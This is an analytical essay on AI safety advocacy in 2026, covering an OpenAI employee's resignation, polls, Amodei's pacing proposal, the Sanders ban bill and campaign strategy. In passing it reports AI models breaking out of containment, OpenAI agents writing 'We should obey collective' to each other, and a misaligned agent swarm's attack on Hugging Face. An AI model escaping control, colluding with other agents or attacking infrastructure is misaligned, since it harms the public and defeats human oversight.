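One explanation is that Coxon gave up his shares. Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and he left after four, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. But he told Axios this only after the post had reached 115 million views, so it can't explain the initial spread. Kokotajlo had also been ready to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. The resignation itself may matter more than the money given up. Over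 a thousand people signed the July letter, some far more senior than Coxon, but none had to quit to do it, and one man's resignation makes a more interesting story than a list of names.

The summer's incidents had made the danger easier to believe. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI. Hinton and Kokotajlo had no such examples to cite. The July letter came a week after the most famous break-in, but it still didn't have the same effect. By September, though, people also knew what the OpenAI agents had written to each other, including "We should obey collective".

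AI had also just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* cites the proof as another sign that AI was advancing too quickly for its makers to control. The proof probably impressed the technology enthusiasts and journalists who share posts early on, but it is less likely to have alarmed the general public.

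Earlier campaigns may have prepared people to take Coxon seriously. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, reported by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% already thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. But Mrinank Sharma drew much less attention when he left Anthropic in February 2026, after MIRI's book and most of the best-known videos had come out. The comparison is imperfect because Coxon's claim was much easier to repeat. Sharma warned of many interconnected crises besides AI, in a letter that NE Herald's *‘World in peril’* (2026) describes as poetic, with references to Rilke.

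Chance probably played a part too. People share what others are already sharing, so small early differences can decide which of several similar posts spreads widely.

An experiment could separate some of these causes. Researchers would show several thousand people Coxon's words and randomly attribute them to someone who had quit, a current employee or an outside campaigner. They would also tell a random half about the Hugging Face attack and a random half about the Navier–Stokes proof, then measure who believed the warning and who shared it. The experiment wouldn't test the effect of earlier campaigns, because researchers can't randomly assign people to watch two years of videos. X's records of who shared the post first would help with that. If those people mostly followed AI safety accounts, the movement had at least built the network that first spread the post.

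### A slowdown or a ban

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the following weekend. He said two things had changed his mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

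Amodei proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Amodei wrote that a slowdown had "made little sense" in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

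Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, also expressed support. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's alternative would delay the release of more capable models, whereas Coxon had raised a possible ban on them less than a week earlier.

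ControlAI had already rejected that idea. Commenting on an earlier essay by Amodei, ControlAI's Amadori wrote that the world must restrict the development of powerful AI, not just its deployment. After the September essay, Miotti argued that slowing down would do nothing to prevent extinction, and that governments must prohibit superintelligence worldwide while leaving other AI alone. He and Amodei disagree mainly about what extra time would achieve. Pacing could save everyone if researchers can learn to control superintelligence in a year or two, but otherwise it just postpones the disaster.

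Several of these demands were older than Coxon's post:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Ask | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees | Government help to develop tools for slowing AI | Short statement |
| 3 September | Senator Sanders and Representative Casar | Permanent ban on superintelligence, pause on advanced AI | Summary, then a bill on 23 September |
| 4 September | State legislators | Labs to slow down together | Letter |
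| 8 September | ControlAI and Alex Sobel MP | Ban on superintelligence | British bill |
| 8 September | Coxon | Pacing deals, perhaps a temporary ban on capability gains | Thread on X |
| 12–13 September | Amodei | Outside evaluators, then coordination | Essay |

The state legislators whose letter the New York State Assembly (2026) published had led the work on three state AI safety laws. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the summer's break-ins. Coxon can't have caused Sanders and Casar's bill, but he brought it a larger audience.

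Early preparation helped. ControlAI already had its draft American bill, and the Future of Life Institute held its assembly in Washington a week after the resignation, with Sanders and Steve Bannon both speaking. But Team Human's petition didn't open until 3 October. Even prepared groups struggled to handle the interest. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Shapira that its biggest problem was capacity, because so many people were offering to help.

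The central definition in Sanders's bill changed during the three weeks he had to turn his summary into legislation. The summary covered any AI that could match or exceed humans across "a broad range" of tasks, which might have included models already on sale. The version introduced on 23 September, quoted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Sanders answered the advocates of pacing by saying that a driver racing towards a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal".

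President Trump rejected both a slowdown and a ban. He also told the United Nations that American government documents would now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the new term catches on, a call to ban superintelligence will sound like a call to ban all AI, which ControlAI has tried to avoid.

Advocates of pacing seem to have drawn the most attention. Reuters asked Americans whether slowing AI would be good, and Politico asked about pausing it. Pacing also produced visible results without any law. In October Anthropic announced that six staff of the evaluator METR had employee-like access, and in November OpenAI reached agreements with four outside groups. The Sanders bill was still in committee. The bill also made Shapira worry that AI safety was becoming a Democratic weapon against Trump. Steinhauser replied that the movement could avoid this, and named Senator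 Josh Hawley and Governor Ron DeSantis as Republican allies.

### Polls before and after

Public concern was rising well before September. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) used a June survey to describe worry that had grown over several years. In October, Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that AI had entered the top ten fears in Chapman University's annual survey for the first time. Chapman had collected the answers in the spring, before the autumn's news.

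Only the Reuters/Ipsos poll asked the same question shortly before and after Coxon resigned. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the poll that ended on 20 September. The later poll had 1,277 respondents. If the August one was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of up to:

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277) = about 3.8 points

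So the three-point rise may not be real. The August figure also came after the Hugging Face attack, so this comparison leaves out any effect the attack had already had.

Polls about extinction used different questions. Besides Jain's, there were polls for Politico (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026), by Quinnipiac University (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and for ABC News and the Washington Post (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

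| Poll | Date in 2026 | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May–3 June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| Politico (The Blaze) | 13–15 September | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September | Concern about a threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
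| ABC/Post (The Pulse of NH) | October | Risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 33% high |

People can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, so the gap between Jain's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that fear nearly tripled over the summer. A commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it* had criticized an older YouGov question for this reason, which asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Politico's headline figure of 63% likewise depends on counting everyone who saw a moderate risk.

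Answers to the YouGov question can at least be compared over time. In November 2023, 43% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Another YouGov report found that overall concern rose during 2025, so Coxon can't be responsible for the whole increase. The gap between liberals and conservatives suggests that Shapira's worry about polarisation is reasonable.

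It is harder to track how important people consider AI. In Jain's poll, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues, and most of those who expected extinction did not include it. Pew's autumn survey used a different question, so the two can't be compared to see whether that share rose. It is also unclear whom a worried voter would have supported. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in late September, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

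No pollster appears to have repeated any of these extinction questions in November or December, so it isn't known whether the public stayed as worried as it was in September. Company heads and officials kept discussing the subject. Amodei published a second essay on pacing, with principles for legislation, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and found inadequate. At the end of November, the British prime minister was promising to seek an international compact.

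### Whether the warnings are advertising

Some people had suspected that the 2023 extinction statement was marketing. Amodei's essay raised the same suspicion because it came out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf was willing to accept that Amodei's concern was genuine, but in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he noted that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay the share sale. He also thought the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors failed, because bank supervisors are backed by the threat of serious government penalties.

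Noahpinion answered the charge of insincerity by arguing that a slowdown would hurt the leading companies by letting smaller rivals catch up. That would be true if the leaders slowed down alone, but an agreement that slows every company can benefit them. Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown and wrote that it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

What people gave up is better evidence of whether the warnings are advertising. Pointer reported that OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model over safety concerns and postponed its share sale. Coxon still owns OpenAI shares, which could gain value if investors come to think AI is more powerful, but someone trying to promote the company would be unlikely to accuse it, as he did, of gambling with people's lives. He also said executives sound calmer in the press than in private, which is the opposite of what one would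 expect if the warnings were advertising.

Some current employees went further than Coxon or Amodei. The Los Angeles Times reported that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, publicly supported the Sanders bill. Their support is hard to see as marketing, because the bill calls for prison sentences in their own industry.

Even sincere warnings can sound like marketing to people who distrust the companies. Campaigners can partly avoid this by citing the Hugging Face attack itself, as Engagious did in its second script, because METR investigated the attack from outside OpenAI.

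## How the four choices constrain one another

The table sets out the choices behind each of the eight cases, with the ask and the furthest result on record.

| Case | Audience | Message and tone | Channel | Artifact | Ask | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's book | Policymakers, advisers, the public | Superintelligence would kill everyone; blunt | Bookshops, interviews, briefings | Book | Worldwide halt | A congressman whom the book persuaded co-wrote a bill to ban superintelligence |
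| Open letters | Experts, officials, journalists | One agreed claim; brief and sober | News coverage | Signed statement | From nothing specific to a prohibition | The president of the European Commission quoted one |
| ControlAI's briefings | Legislators | Extinction risk; blunt in person, milder on paper | Private meetings | Briefing, statement, draft bill | Sign, then back a ban | A British bill with more than 70 parliamentary supporters |
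| FLI's advertisements | Voters in five states | Protect children and work; warm | Television, streaming, online | 60-second films | Support regulation | No published measure |
| Online video | Viewers of popular channels | From storytelling to urgent appeals | YouTube, TikTok | Videos | Often none, sometimes an email | More than 2,000 emails from one video |
| *AI 2027* and *The AI Doc* | General and policy audiences | A detailed story; measured | Website, podcasts, cinemas | Scenario, documentary | None | The vice president read *AI 2027*, and its lead author testified in the Senate |
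| Street protest | Companies, politicians, possible recruits | Stop or pause; urgent | Streets, local news | Marches, blockades, hunger strikes | A pause, sometimes conditional | 60 British parliamentarians repeated one protest's complaint |
| Employee warnings | Colleagues, government, then everyone | Companies may lose control; alarmed | X, news coverage | Thread, statement, essay | Tools and agreements to slow AI | Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to admit outside evaluators |

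None of these campaigns has produced a national law. The last column also makes them look more effective than they were, because it gives the best result in each case and most of those results had other causes too. Still, MIRI, ControlAI and the employees made requests to people who could grant them, and some of those people then did something on the public record. The advertisements and the scenario asked the public for something vague or for nothing, and so far there is little evidence that they achieved more than attention. The size of the request explains less than one might expect. MIRI sought a worldwide halt and got a sympathetic bill, while FLI's advertisements called only for regulation and have no measured result.

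The four choices depend on one another, so a group that has made two or three of them has often settled the rest without noticing.

### How much argument fits

A group that buys television time rules out most asks that depend on MIRI's argument. The argument has several steps, and a listener who misses one has no reason to accept the conclusion. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a 60-second advertisement holds about 150 words, and a half-hour meeting with half the time left for questions holds about 2,250. The argument fits in a book and, with practice, in a meeting. An advertisement has room for something viewers already half believe, such as that machines can't raise children.

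Groups get round this by using one channel to lead to another. *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (Alfour, 2026) describes ControlAI's method as getting attention first and giving information second. The group's cold emails only have to persuade a politician that a meeting is worth half an hour.

One exposure rarely changes a mind, whatever the channel. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with canvassers shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The essay concludes that a single half-hour meeting with a busy official will achieve almost nothing. ControlAI's high conversion rate seems to contradict this, but its statement is easy to sign.

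### Who else is listening

Officials hear what a group tells the public, and their staff can look up anything they missed. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, wrote that one internet search will show which side an advocate took on SB-1047, a fiercely contested California AI bill. He expected officials to recognise an "AI safety" advocate who returned with the same proposals relabelled "AI security".

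That makes it risky to write a separate message for each audience. CeSIA's head describes an international consultation for which about ten organisations drafted a joint submission that named no risk, not even cyberattacks. They hoped a vague text would gain them access, and worried that officials would dismiss a specific one without reading it. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own. Most of the ten had already signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, so an official who looked them up could have guessed what they feared and wondered why they hadn't said it.

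A group can still vary its emphasis, as ControlAI does between its meetings and its statement, because a politician who compares the two will find the same view expressed more strongly in one than in the other.

### Messengers and their money

Even a well-written briefing fails if its readers distrust the person delivering it. Effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good, supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety. Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and that humanists should take the lead. Some insiders share the worry. Transformer quotes a METR researcher as saying that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong".

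Funding raises the same problem. Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, launched a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Anthropic had given the group $20 million, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Shapira that big technology companies' money probably won't change public opinion on AI much, because Americans don't trust the companies. He seems to have meant money spent against regulation, but a suspicious conservative could distrust Anthropic's money for the same reason.

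CeSIA's head encountered this distrust in ministers' offices after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability. Officials asked whether this was just hype. Being independent of Anthropic, CeSIA's head could tell them that the company was very good at marketing but the underlying trend was real, which Anthropic could hardly have said about itself.

### Broad coalitions and small asks

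In 2025 Republicans put a provision into a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes opposition ranging from Bernie Sanders and union leaders to Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and 17 Republican governors. The Senate dropped the provision. The opponents wanted very different state laws, but they only had to agree on removing the provision.

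Passing a new law takes more agreement. Each partner can object to the parts it dislikes, so the resulting proposal is usually either small or, like the Pro-Human AI Declaration, long and only loosely supported. PauseAI US deals with this by welcoming people who are concerned about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions, as it told Transformer for *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

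The CeSIA essay recommends as a model the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to make one demand and won a Nobel Prize. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined the resulting treaty, so a shared demand can lead to a United Nations treaty without binding the governments that matter most.

Leaving a coalition also has drawbacks. In October 2025, Leicht and another policy writer, Dean Ball, urged safety advocates to consider a deal over a federal law that would override state AI laws. In response, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued that it would backfire for advocates to abandon their allies for a narrow bargain.

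### Ready before the news

A book can take a year or more to write and publish, while public attention may last only weeks. Mowshowitz wrote in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that MIRI's book had convinced Representative Casar of the danger, so he was ready to respond when the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation made the news. That autumn, Nate Soares arranged to meet one representative in Washington, and about six members came by. They asked basic questions such as "How much time do we have?" Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario was by then about 18 months old, testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI.

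CeSIA had a worse experience with Mythos. Its head tried to use the news to start conversations about wider risks, but admits that the think tank was too slow. The essay borrows its explanation from Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, who argues that an event changes someone's mind only if they already believe that such an event signals danger, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Campaigners have to supply most of that beforehand.

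A group must therefore fund durable material when few people want it. A manager who judged MIRI's book by its quarterly reach would have cancelled it long before Casar could read it.

### One organisation or several

Reputation is probably the best reason to specialise. CeSIA's head writes that international institutions invite it into technical and diplomatic meetings partly because they see it as a serious organisation, and that groups that only campaign hit a "glass ceiling" there. A group that blockades offices would find it hard to get into those meetings. In established policy fields, some organisations work inside institutions and others press from outside.

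The public and experts also have different skills. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that the public should make the issue impossible to ignore and experts should write the rules. It cites a British AI bill whose well-meaning drafters used loose, emotive definitions that didn't survive expert scrutiny.

Several organisations can also independently give an official the same advice, which CeSIA's head considers far more persuasive than novelty. The essay criticises funders for treating such repetition as redundant. Funders should still check that the organisations are independent, because an official who learns that five groups share a donor may count them as one.

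When organisations specialise, they lose people in the handover from one to another. A video studio can alarm a million viewers and send none of them to the group that needs people to write letters. The two organisations can fix this without merging if they agree on where the link at the end of the video leads.

Contradictory messages are a bigger danger, and they do the most harm when the asks conflict. After the November 2026 elections, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* described a debate over whether to persuade AI developers to stop advancing capabilities or to make sure that the most responsible developers stay ahead. A legislator can't support both, and one who hears both from self-described AI safety advocates has a good excuse to wait. Different reasons for the same ask are much less of a problem, because a pastor and a security researcher can each give a senator a separate reason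 to vote for testing.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab made a similar point about the climate movement in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Climate groups use tactics from street protest to shareholder activism, and she thinks the mixture works because the groups share the goal of slowing and reversing warming. Striking screenwriters, opponents of a local data center and researchers worried about superintelligence have no such common goal. She suggested that these groups meet regularly to look for one, but wasn't sure they could find it.

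Too much agreement can also cause problems. In *the flood*, Leicht worried that a few like-minded groups dominate safety advocacy in Washington. He wondered how many sympathetic policymakers had rejected a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte simply because they trusted those groups, and he would have liked some funding for a dissenting view, though he accepted that the bill was very unlikely to pass anyway. Dissenters waste money and confuse people if the shared position is right, but they may be the only ones in a position to say so if it is wrong.

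### Letting more people in

In April 2026 Transformer argued that AI safety needs a much broader coalition. Alex McCoy of Humans First told Transformer that the cause will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have power of their own. He expects that Congress will legislate on AI either way and that organised groups will shape the result. He also thinks the people already suffering from AI will fight hardest, and few of them work in AI safety.

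Turnout supports him. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. At about the same time, a petition in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center.

John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, wants campaigners to approach people worried about their children, their jobs or a data center behind the local school. He told Transformer that the movement's best option would be an "army of surrogates who are regular people", talking to their own communities. His brief time at the Center for AI Safety shows why those surrogates would need training.

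Leicht objected in the same article that a movement that took up every complaint about AI would end up dropping extinction risk. He thinks that AI safety's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could destroy both.

In the autumn's elections, voters backed restrictions or rejected new developments in 44 of the 45 data center questions with completed counts, the Center for AI Safety reported. But it warned that companies can build elsewhere or improve AI with better algorithms, so these votes may barely delay superintelligence. Some of the newly elected progressives do favour a pause on AI development, though. Hashim wrote in *AI populism's safety problem* that populism might be the only way to get extinction risk considered at all, but that the foundations of a lasting coalition looked shaky.

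Before joining a coalition, a group can consider what would happen if its partners got everything they wanted. If companies could still build superintelligence then, the group needs a separate ask and should tell its partners so at the start.

The Alliance for Secure AI addresses new audiences without changing its subject. Steinhauser helped build the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and managed a Republican senator's campaign. His wife Randan leads the Alliance's Faith Coalition. She told Shapira that people who believe God created humans in his image have a moral obligation to stand up for humanity. Her argument is about losing control of superintelligence, but she makes it in terms a congregation already uses. Shapira doubted that modest laws and data center protests would lead to limits on superintelligence in time. The Steinhausers replied that such efforts are how a coalition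 gets built, though neither side can prove its case yet.

Groups that address the same audience can ask for very different things. The similarly named Alliance for a Better Future also addresses conservatives and parents, and planned to spend at least eight figures in 2026, according to its launch announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026). It wants protection for children and workers, and its chairman talks about how America can win the AI race. It could be a useful ally for a law on chatbots or liability, but probably not for a worldwide halt.

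### Long reading and no request

In 2026, people inside the movement complained that much of its communication is too long and ends without a political request. One counted nine emails about AI safety in a single week, averaging 2,699 words each. Reading them all would take more than an hour and a half, not counting the longer articles they linked to. Another critic noted that the 80,000 Hours video channel directs viewers to a newsletter, which no politician will notice.

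The missing request is the worse fault, and the easier one to fix, since adding a request to a long article takes one sentence. The CeSIA essay calls "awareness without asks" the main way that raising the alarm goes wrong. It discusses an argument that alarmed people with no proposal to support may do something harmful instead, such as founding another AI company to beat the others.

Some audiences need depth, so cutting the article may do damage. If an official adopts a recommendation without understanding the reason for it, nobody can defend it once it becomes inconvenient, according to the same essay. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz found that senators at the hearing on rogue AI had grasped the reasoning themselves. The senators said that if people only partly understand today's models, they will understand even less once models build their own successors. One asked whether Congress should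 simply make that illegal, a question that a one-line slogan would probably not have prepared him to ask.

The reader who counted the emails didn't want them shortened either, but asked for short material to go with them. A group could put a two-minute version in front of each long piece and end both with the same request. Casar's staff could then read the book, and a voter with two minutes would still learn whom to write to.

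### Sharing research, as climate groups do

The climate communicator who wanted a version of Climate Outreach for AI safety has since turned the idea into a project, Common Signals. He proposes to test messages and messengers on about 2,000 American adults, group the answers by respondents' values, and publish everything free. The pilot would cost $58,000, under 1% of the budget for FLI's advertising campaign, and a reduced version would cost $12,000. The project had attracted no bids on the funding site Manifund by August 2026.

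Price is a strong argument for it, because most groups can't afford a study of their own. A neutral body could also publish a disappointing result that a campaign might prefer to withhold. Common Signals would consider it worth publishing a finding that messages work equally well on everyone, and it claims only to build a public mandate, not to get particular laws passed.

Parts of such a body already exist. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a free toolkit for advocates, and the Pro-Human AI Coalition, with more than 50 member organisations, has a team working on tested messages. Both seem to lack evidence about trusted messengers and training for those messengers, which a new body would need to add.

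The comparison with climate is also weaker than it looks. The United Nations climate process admits 3,907 nonprofits as observers, whereas the CeSIA essay counts about 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people in AI safety governance, so the research would have far fewer users. Opinion about AI may shift faster than a six-month study can follow, as it seemed to between Engagious's two rounds of focus groups. Small, frequent surveys might therefore be more useful than one large one. Good shared research also doesn't guarantee that an issue will stay nonpartisan, since climate change became partisan in the United States anyway.

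### Two plans for one law

Suppose a group has five staff and a budget of $1 million a year. Salaries and overheads take $700,000, or $140,000 per person, leaving $300,000. The group wants one federal law, which would require independent tests of the most powerful AI models before release, and a friendly member of the House has already introduced the bill. The group and its targets are invented, but some of the rates below come from real campaigns.

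| | Plan for legislators | Plan for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 120 undecided House members and their staff | Voters in three undecided members' districts |
| Message and tone | The full reasoning, including loss of control; calm and candid | The Hugging Face attack, then the case for testing; plain |
| Messenger | A security expert with no ties to AI companies | Local parents, clergy and hospital IT staff |
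| Channel | Private meetings | Local advertising and town halls |
| Artifact | Two-page brief, with a longer paper behind it | One-minute film and a letter-writing page |
| Ask | Co-sponsor the bill | Ask your representative to co-sponsor the bill |
| Weakest assumption | Members who agree will put their names to the bill | Viewers who agree will contact their representative |
| First measure | Co-sponsors among briefed and unbriefed offices | Personal letters from advertised and unadvertised districts |
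| Change course if | Briefed offices are fewer than seven co-sponsors ahead after six months | Advertised districts average fewer than 100 extra letters after three months |

For the first plan, ControlAI's American work gives a rough idea of pace:

90 offices ÷ 9 months ÷ 1.2 staff = about 8 offices per person per month

At that rate three advocates could brief 60 offices in two and a half months. The group should draw those 60 at random from its list of 120 and leave the others until later. Suppose that after six months nine of the briefed offices have co-sponsored (15%) and three of the unbriefed ones have (5%). Chance alone could produce a gap of up to:

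1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 60 + 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 60) = about 10.6 points

The ten-point gap is just inside that range, so the table sets the threshold at a lead of seven offices instead of six. A smaller lead wouldn't prove that briefings fail, but a group with one year of funding can't wait for a subtler effect. If the lead falls short, the group should ask the offices why they held back. If they say no constituent has mentioned the bill, the group has a reason to try the public plan. If they say party leaders will never schedule a vote, more meetings with the same people won't help, and the group should try to attach its measure to a larger bill, as Sobel did in Britain.

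The public plan has to be local because the money is so small. Spread over the whole country, $250,000 is less than a tenth of a cent per person. A House district has about 760,000 residents, so at the rate FLI budgeted for North Carolina the cost would be:

760,000 × $0.11 = about $84,000 per district

So $250,000 pays for three districts, with $50,000 left for town halls and a survey. The group should choose six suitable districts, advertise in three of them picked at random, and open the letter page to all six. With so few districts, one local scandal could distort the comparison, so the group should also read a sample of the letters to see what prompted them.

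At 100 extra letters per district, each letter would cost more than $800. Three advocates who brief 300 offices a year cost about $1,400 per office in salaries, so two letters would cost more than briefing one congressional office. If the survey shows that viewers agree with the film but few write, the group should change its request or its messenger before it pays for more advertising. If many letters arrive but the members still offer only sympathy, the advocates should visit those three offices next.

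A group this small should probably start with legislators. It can't add much to public campaigns with budgets of $8 million or $15 million, but it can use the concern they create. If another incident like the Hugging Face attack fills the news partway through the year, the group should abandon the random order and brief every office that calls.
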